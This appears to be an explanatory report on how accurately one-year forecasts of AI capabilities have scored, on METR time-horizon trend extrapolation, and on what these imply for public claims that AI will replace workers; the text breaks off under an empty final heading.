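# Forecasting AI capabilities one year ahead, and what it means for claims that AI will replace workers

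## What the claims say and what they depend on

A capability forecast states what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date, ideally with a probability or a range. Public claims that AI will replace workers nearly always depend on such a forecast. Anyone who expects AI to take over bookkeeping by 2028 must also expect some AI system to be able to keep books by then. Executives, investors and researchers have made such claims for about a decade, with deadlines from six months to fifteen years away, and several have since revised theirs.

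### Three dated claims

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks, including those of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* quotes him at greater length, saying that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. He gave no number of jobs and no probability. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, covered the interview for Fortune under a headline that referred to "all white-collar work" instead of most tasks. In June Suleyman said he had been talking about tasks, not jobs.

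In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He gave no probability, and "could" fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% one. The end date is also unclear, because Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported the warning again in November 2026 with the same five-year limit, and a reader who counts from that article arrives at late 2031.

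The newest of the three comes from Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2019 Lee predicted that AI could displace about 40% of the world's jobs within 15 years (by 2034). *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 he called that "a very conservative estimate", without giving a new figure or date. His reason was that language models and agents (AI programs that carry out work in many steps on their own) had advanced faster than he predicted. He did not say whether employers had also adopted AI faster than he expected.

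A claim can include a number without making clear what the number counts. Ganglani also cites a September 2026 projection for the United States by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, in which about 36 million jobs are displaced and about 41 million are created by 2035, and about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Someone could describe this projection as a loss of about 36 million jobs, a net gain of about 5 million, or a possible change of occupation for about 11 million workers.

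### Models, benchmarks and forecasts

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models existing at a given date, whether or not its maker has released it. Models don't stay in this group for long. In late 2025, four companies released major new models within 25 days, and each briefly led the capability rankings before the next one overtook it, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A forecast for next year is therefore mostly about models that nobody outside the companies has used, including some that nobody has built.

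Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, is a set of very hard academic questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Benchmarks make forecasts easy to check. *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's yearly collection of forecasts, includes one from a social media user who expected a score of 75% on that exam by the end of 2025. The best score Taylor found was 37.2%, so the forecast was wrong. Elon Musk's 2024 remark that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" the following year is harder to judge. Taylor could only mark it "mostly false", because AI systems are so much better at some things than at others that it is hard to make a single comparison with a person.

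A flat prediction names one outcome and one date. In August 2026 Musk made another, this time about work. He expects AI to match or exceed people at nearly all digital work by the end of 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026). In a forecast with a range, the forecaster spreads confidence over several dates or outcomes. The median is the value the forecaster thinks is as likely to be exceeded as not. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts, is 2028, which means he thinks it is about as likely to come later as sooner.

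Probabilistic forecasts are harder to check than flat predictions. A flat prediction that fails is wrong, but someone who gives an event a 30% chance is not necessarily wrong if it happens, so readers need many such forecasts to judge the forecaster. However, readers can see from a probability how much to rely on the claim. The table compares Suleyman, Amodei and Musk with three people in Taylor's collection who stated their confidence as a number.

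| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI fully automates most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other desk workers | February to August 2027 | None ("will") |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs go; unemployment reaches 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | None ("could") |
| Musk, August 2026 | AI matches or exceeds people at nearly all digital work | End of 2027 | None |
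| Andrew Critch, 2025 | AI can replace people, more cheaply, in most jobs, weighted by the power they carry | End of 2028 | 75% |
| Ege Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 2035 | About 30% |
| Guive Assadi, 2025 | US unemployment above 10% for some six-month stretch | 2030 | Under 30% |

Amodei and Assadi were talking about nearly the same event. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of 10% unemployment by 2030, and finds that frightening, could have made both statements, even though they sound opposed. We can't tell whether they disagree until Amodei gives a probability.

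They are also the only two in the table who predicted anything about employment. The other four predicted what AI will be able to do or which tasks it will take over.

### Tasks and jobs

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, are the standard example of the difference. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks, not jobs*, retells the story with the usual objection that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also consult with other physicians and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures by hand. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly.

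Radiology has high exposure to AI, meaning that AI could affect the work, because software can read scans. Exposure is equally high whether the software ends up making radiologists more valuable or less. If software marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist then reads it and makes the diagnosis, the hospital is using AI as an aid, which economists call augmentation. Task automation means that AI does one of the tasks that make up the job, such as reading certain scans that no radiologist looks at. Job replacement means that the hospital needs fewer radiologists because AI does the work.

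A hospital can automate a task completely without replacing anyone, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose that reading scans fills half of a radiologist's hours and that software takes over all of it. Each patient then needs half as much of a radiologist's time. Ten radiologists' worth of patients now needs five, unless the hospital sees twice as many patients, in which case it still needs ten. In general, if AI takes over a share *a* of the human time per patient, the number of radiologists holds steady only if the number of patients grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). At half the time that factor is 2. At 90% it is 10. (Time spent checking the software's output counts as human time, so *a* is usually smaller than a demonstration suggests.)

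Amodei himself used the 90% case in May 2026, when he said that if AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why*). He was appealing to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. Under the formula, his argument assumes that customers want ten times as much of the product, which is plausible for some kinds of software but hard to believe for products such as tax returns.

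Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, thinks there will usually be enough demand to keep people employed. He cites radiology, where hospitals have a long backlog of patients, so reading scans faster lets them admit more people and hire more staff. The number of practising radiologists did grow by about 12% between 2010 and 2022. This is weaker evidence against Hinton's forecast than it looks, because half of those years came before he made it, and a rising headcount does not show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without the software. Huang also sells the hardware that AI runs on, which gives him reasons to prefer a future in which AI destroys no jobs. The Irish Times column *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (October 2026) argues more generally, without relying on demand, that people who predict the end of office work underrate what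 other people's jobs involve.

### The argument in four steps

The claim that AI will replace a large share of radiologists by 2030, for example, will come true only if four things happen by then.

1. Some AI system is able to do the work in question, or enough of it to matter.
2. The system does the work reliably in practice, on blurred images and rare conditions as well as on a benchmark's test cases.
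3. Hospitals adopt it, which means paying for it, satisfying regulators and deciding who answers for its mistakes.
4. Hospitals then employ fewer radiologists, instead of treating more patients or giving the radiologists other work.

The claim needs all four steps to hold, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Someone who gives step 1 at most a 60% chance cannot consistently be 90% sure of the whole claim, however certain it seems that hospitals would take the opportunity. The record of misses in both directions suggests that step 1 is hard to forecast even a year ahead. If so, that limits how confident anyone should be in a dated claim about replacement, and the later steps can only lower that limit.

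Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability existing, organisations using it, and society measurably changing. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct, because they are predicting different things. Answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers also differed by target. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues read the second target as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some of the gap is probably due to wording, though, as they also report that changing the framing alone can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

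The argument does not support confident denials that AI will replace workers if those denials rest on what AI cannot do. Someone who cannot forecast step 1 cannot rule it out either, and Lee's error was to expect too little. The argument also does not apply where today's models can already do the work, because next year's capabilities then do not matter and only steps 2 to 4 are in doubt.

Forecasts can also affect jobs before step 1 happens. Axios disclosed in its own article that its managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before the company approves the position. An employer with such a rule can leave a position empty because of a forecast. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, the job will still have gone unfilled for a while, although AI will have replaced nobody by the definition above.

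How much the argument weakens a particular claim depends first on how large one-year forecasting errors are compared with the margin by which AI is expected to exceed the job's requirements. An ordinary error could reverse the conclusion if the forecaster expects AI to barely meet those requirements by the deadline, but not if the forecaster expects AI to far exceed them.

The claims also depend on whether companies replace workers soon after AI becomes capable enough. The Axios article assumes they will switch almost overnight once AI works as well as people do. If so, a capability forecast that is wrong by a year makes the jobs forecast wrong by about a year. If the steps between capable AI and job losses are slow, errors about capability matter much less, and a claim with an 18-month deadline can fail even when its author was right about the technology. Sarma and colleagues cite precedents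 for both slow and fast change. American factories took two to four decades to get sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

People who doubt near-term job losses give different reasons, and not all of those reasons depend on how fast AI improves. In the 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also sees no material rise in US unemployment from AI so far, and expects none worth noticing by the summer of 2027. But his explanation, in Lichtenberg's account, is that AI's abilities are still uneven: no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue has all of its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs people to direct the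 system and catch its errors. If McCrory is right about the cause, a year of unexpectedly fast progress could change his forecast, but it would not change Narayanan's.

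## How one-year forecasts of AI progress have scored

To measure the typical error of a one-year forecast, we need forecasts that people wrote down in advance, about quantities that were later measured. Few exist, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts (those whose outcome is now known) among the field's main weaknesses. The best sets cover 2021 to 2023 and 2025, and a few forecasts for 2026 are far enough along to compare with events.

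### Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. They asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years, and offered $5,000 in prize money per question. Forecasters entered full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check both their central guesses and how much uncertainty they had allowed for.

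One benchmark was MATH, which consists of competition problems for high-school students. The best model scored 6.9% at the time of the forecasts, and the forecasters' central guess for June 2022 was 12.7%. The best score turned out to be 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI forecasting one year in*, 2022), a level they had not expected until 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. They predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored 68%. On both benchmarks, they had given scores that high a very low probability. They did better on the other two benchmarks. Progress in classifying short videos was somewhat faster than they predicted, and progress in recognising images altered to fool the software was somewhat slower.

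Almost all the error in the MATH forecast came from one model. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published the result on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. A year's progress on a benchmark can come from a single release, and the accuracy of a forecast for a fixed date then depends heavily on whether the release comes before or after that date.

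Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters were simply bad at forecasting. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which may have made some of their ranges too narrow. But he had also commissioned a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, whose ranges were not limited. The 2022 score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so it was already higher than they thought likely for 2026. Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because models were nowhere near solving it.

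A commenter on the post suggested looking at how fast scores rose on earlier benchmarks just after their release. The best score on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, so the jump on MATH had at least one precedent.

Forecasts for the next year were better. Steinhardt entered his own for June 2023, based on a one-hour exercise with his group described in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, which means he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he ranked himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, followed by the AI experts in a separate tournament, that tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting all kinds of events), and finally Hypermind's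 forecasters. The superforecasters had at first given only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024, and it did so a year early. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two models that already existed would have scored 74.2%.

In 2022 Steinhardt thought AI experts were even worse than professional forecasters at predicting AI progress, so the ranking surprised him. One explanation he offers is that he had judged the experts by what they said in hallway conversations, while in 2023 they wrote down numbers and had a small reward for getting them right. Most public statements about AI and jobs are more like the hallway conversations than the 2023 forecasts.

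### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The largest scored set of forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and every question was optional. The organisers promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and through their own networks. Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, so some of their followers probably took part. After filtering, 421 respondents remained.

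The research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results with the organisers in early 2026. Of the respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

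The table compares their median forecasts with what happened by the end of 2025. The fifth column divides the actual gain since the start of the survey by the gain the median respondent expected, so 1 is an exact forecast and 2 means the gain was twice as large as expected. The last column uses the ranges that just over a third of respondents also gave, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

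| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported problems in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 | 87.0% |
| Cybench: professional hacking-competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70.0% |
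| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 | 73.0% |

The FrontierMath forecast appears to be the most accurate of the seven because two opposite errors offset each other. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. Epoch AI's analyst also forecast too high. In May 2025 the analyst expected a score clearly above 50% by December, and now thinks o3's sudden jump influenced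 that forecast too much.

Among the benchmarks, Cybench had the largest forecast error. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' written reasons and found two likely causes. Some had called the benchmark hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The organisers had also told respondents that the best existing score was 35%, because they didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1.

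The respondents overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that companies train their models specifically for it, and that scores usually climb quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and has no good explanation for why the score stopped near 81%.

Some of the outcomes are uncertain. After publishing, Epoch AI raised its OSWorld figure from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast error. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven tasks in the forecasting question, and Epoch AI suspects that newer, untested models would have scored higher.

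The starting value for revenue was also out of date. The $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But most of the error came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times, which would have raised $6.4 billion to only about $22 billion, while revenue grew about 4.8 times in a year. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) with revenue for the whole year. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much, since nine of the 33 people who explained their forecast clearly had the right definition and only two clearly had the wrong one.

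The respondents expected public concern about technology to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half. Some respondents with the highest forecasts had expected job losses to push AI up the list of national worries, but that did not happen in 2025.

The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A 30% forecast for something that then happened is only weak evidence of a mistake. The weapons question was written to be easy to check, but resolving it took a judgement call. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but Epoch AI's final table counts it as a yes.

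Averaged over the five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% expected from perfect calibration. For revenue, the share was 58%. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the survey tested calibration on only seven outcomes. Everyone who gave a range for Cybench was forecasting the same number, so one unexpected release could make them all miss.

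The organisers ran another survey for 2026, covering benchmark scores, revenues, how much AI speeds up its developers, and public opinion. It closed on 25 January, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The answers to most questions depend on the situation at the end of December.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI companies fully automate programming and then build superhuman AI during 2027. The project included numerical predictions so that it could check the scenario against events. For each prediction, it estimated how fast reality was moving as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall figure at about 65%. At that speed, progress that takes 12 months in the scenario would take about 18.

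The 65% combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Its progress was 0.66 times the forecast pace when measured against the graph published with the scenario, which contained an error, and 1.04 times when measured against a central run of the underlying model.

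The total also depends on how the project averages. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again. It estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the predicted pace and used 75% as its working figure. Some of the rise from the previous estimate may come from changes in method. The project dropped older predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly. The scenario's worst numerical miss was public concern about AI, which had not risen in the poll the project was using. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the project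 saw no sign of that.

By November, one quantity, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, had moved ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it was about five months ahead. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speed-up at that level below 4%.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

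Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey. But in a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she found that she had overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark, with FrontierMath the exception. She had underestimated revenue, forecasting about $17 billion when the outcome was about $30.5 billion. The post also includes her forecasts for the coming year.

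Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this horizon at a 50% success rate on software tasks. The best model when she made the forecast, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of just under five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few hours because recent progress seemed faster.

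Cotra abandoned the forecast seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought AI agents were unlikely to still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours. She acknowledged that the measurement was rough. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its task set contained few long tasks and the best models could already do nearly all of them. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra also wondered whether time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks of work, since people can usually split a long project into shorter pieces.

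METR published its next update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI skills relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Cotra's March guess was about the kind of task in the old set. A model's horizon can differ from one kind of task to another, so a figure from the new set does not show which of her two forecasts was better. She had said in January that METR would need new tasks to measure horizons of even 24 hours, and that she was not thinking much about how they would affect the number.

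In January she had also listed ten things that AI might do by the end of the year, in five pairs. Each pair had an easier task that she thought was about 80% likely and a harder one that she thought was about 20% likely. She scored them on Planned Obsolescence as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
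|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at a new strategy game, Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done, but possible by December |
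| Game design | Make a passable two-hour story game from one paragraph | Probably done | Make an excellent text game that lasts ten hours | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done, with perfect scores for several systems | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit, she judged |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted in January. The hardest row to score, on organising events, is the one most like an ordinary job. She thought that AI could already handle each part of a child's party separately, but she couldn't point to a case of an AI organising a whole party. She expected a wedding to show how unreliable AI agents still are on long real-world projects. She also warned that her tasks were easier than average for AI because she had picked ones that were easy to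 specify.

### Yes-or-no predictions

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest graded record of predictions made without probabilities. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Giving half credit for the partly right ones raises the score to 57%.

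Whether 48% is a good record depends on how likely the authors thought each prediction was, and they didn't say. Most predictions were about unusual events, such as a particular company deal falling through, so getting nearly half right may reflect skill. If the authors had been 90% sure of each prediction, though, 48% would be a poor record.

In its editions up to 2024, the State of AI Report scored 75% on predictions about what companies would build and sell, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, with half credit for partly correct predictions. The report attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. For example, the 2018 edition predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 edition marked this wrong, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

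The grades also depend on how a prediction is worded. The State of AI Report counts its prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake the US labs on a major leaderboard as a hit, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development ranking in July 2026. Someone who took the prediction to mean that China would lead in AI overall would have called it a miss.

### Groups, individuals and real-world quantities

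On the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, the gain in 2025 was between 0.8 and 1.7 times what the median respondent expected. Suppose a model scores 60% on a bookkeeping test and a similar group expects 80% in a year. Errors in the same range would put the actual score between 76% and 94%. A claim that depends on a score of 70% would still hold, but one that depends on 80% might not. Steinhardt's first contest was much less accurate, as the gain on MATH was about 7.5 times the forecast gain. Where a group's median was badly wrong about a benchmark, it was too low, which is a reason to doubt confident claims that AI won't be able to do a job next year.

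The median forecast's good record in 2025 may be partly due to who volunteered. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard programming problems as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, new results convinced the institute that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. However, AI Digest's respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected them later, so enthusiasm alone does not explain the median's good record.

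New models can also make a survey out of date while it is still running, as o3 did with AI Digest's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours when the institute's spring 2026 survey opened in April. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public all gave medians of three to four hours for the best time horizon by the end of the year. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, before the last answers were in.

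Individual forecasters have guessed both too high and too low, often in successive years. Cotra expected too much of benchmarks in 2025, then decided by March 2026 that she had expected too little. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Progress turned out to be only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who finished 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey, did worst on RE-Bench, where his forecast was too high. Taking the median of a few hundred people's forecasts cancels many such errors. Public claims about jobs nearly always come from one person, so their errors aren't averaged out in this way.

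Forecasters missed real-world quantities by more, and in no consistent direction. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. An earlier revenue forecast, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, was too high. It sketched AI revenue running at about $100 billion a year, while *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) puts the most generous estimate at about $60 billion as of March 2026. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world quantities partly because good data to extrapolate from is scarcer. Employment is also a real-world quantity, so forecasts of it may be similarly inaccurate.

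The evidence is thin in other ways. The AI Digest survey had seven numerical questions and covered one year, and Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks, two of which are now poor tests of whether an AI can do office work. The respondents chose to take part, and the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, also decided how the survey's questions resolved, so he kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so forecasters rarely get to predict the same test many times and learn from their mistakes.

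AI Digest's 2025 survey and Cotra's list for 2026 included no questions about employment, so these records don't test forecasts that AI will cut a given kind of job by a given date.

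## Extending benchmark trends into next year

Some of the AI Digest respondents who guessed too low on Cybench had not looked at how fast earlier scores were rising. Forecasters can avoid that mistake by extending the trend, which means plotting past results against their dates, fitting a line and reading off next year's value. The best-known example is METR's time-horizon chart, which researchers, engineers and businesspeople repost constantly. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in the AI publication Transformer, they often mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

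### How METR measures a time horizon

METR estimates a model's time horizon in four steps, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes.

1. METR pays skilled people to do a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
2. It has an AI model attempt the same tasks, about eight times each.
3. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at a task of any length.
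4. It reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve is P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)), where P is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person, in minutes. The parameter *a* measures how capable the model is, and *b* measures how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *a* equals *b*·log₂ t, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. A model with *a* = 6 and *b* = 1 has a horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes. Because the formula uses the logarithm of t, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks is the same size step as going from eight hours to sixteen.

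The 64 minutes are a person's time, and the model may take more or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases these times on professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to each project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a model that did the task would often save that person less than two hours. Most real work also depends on earlier conversations and on knowing how things are done in a particular place, but METR designs its tasks to require neither.

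A worker who fails half the time is not much use, so the 80% horizon, about 24 minutes in the example, seems more relevant to jobs. But METR does not estimate it separately. It comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. Suppose the next model improves only on long tasks, which makes the fitted curve flatter, with *a* = 3.5 and *b* = 0.5. Its 50% horizon doubles to 128 minutes, but its 80% horizon falls to about 19, even though it did no worse on any short task. METR (2026) lists this among the limitations of its method and describes the 80% figure as something of an afterthought. An outside reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

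### From seven months to 3.6

The doubling time is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. To estimate it, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that set a record when they came out, then fits a straight line. If the line rises by 0.28 doublings a month, the doubling time is 1 ÷ 0.28, or about 3.6 months.

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had a doubling time of seven months, for models going back to 2019. In August 2025, Greenblatt calculated that the doubling time had been about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimated growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues also estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and found that public models reach time horizons of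 up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The table extends each estimate for twelve months from that 27 hours.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 (models since 2019) | 7 months | 3.3 times | 89 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 (2024 only) | 185 days | 3.9 times | 106 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 (2025 only) | 135 days | 6.5 times | 176 hours |
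| *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, 2026 | About 4 months | 8 times | 216 hours |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

The first estimate, a doubling every seven months, has already failed as a one-year forecast. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and would have reached about three hours by February 2026 at that rate. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, about four times as long. Even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the extrapolation.

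In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizon. It fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then repeated the test from later dates. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for other models. The reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep, and a line fitted only to the earlier models would have missed both.

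### Twelve months from 27 hours

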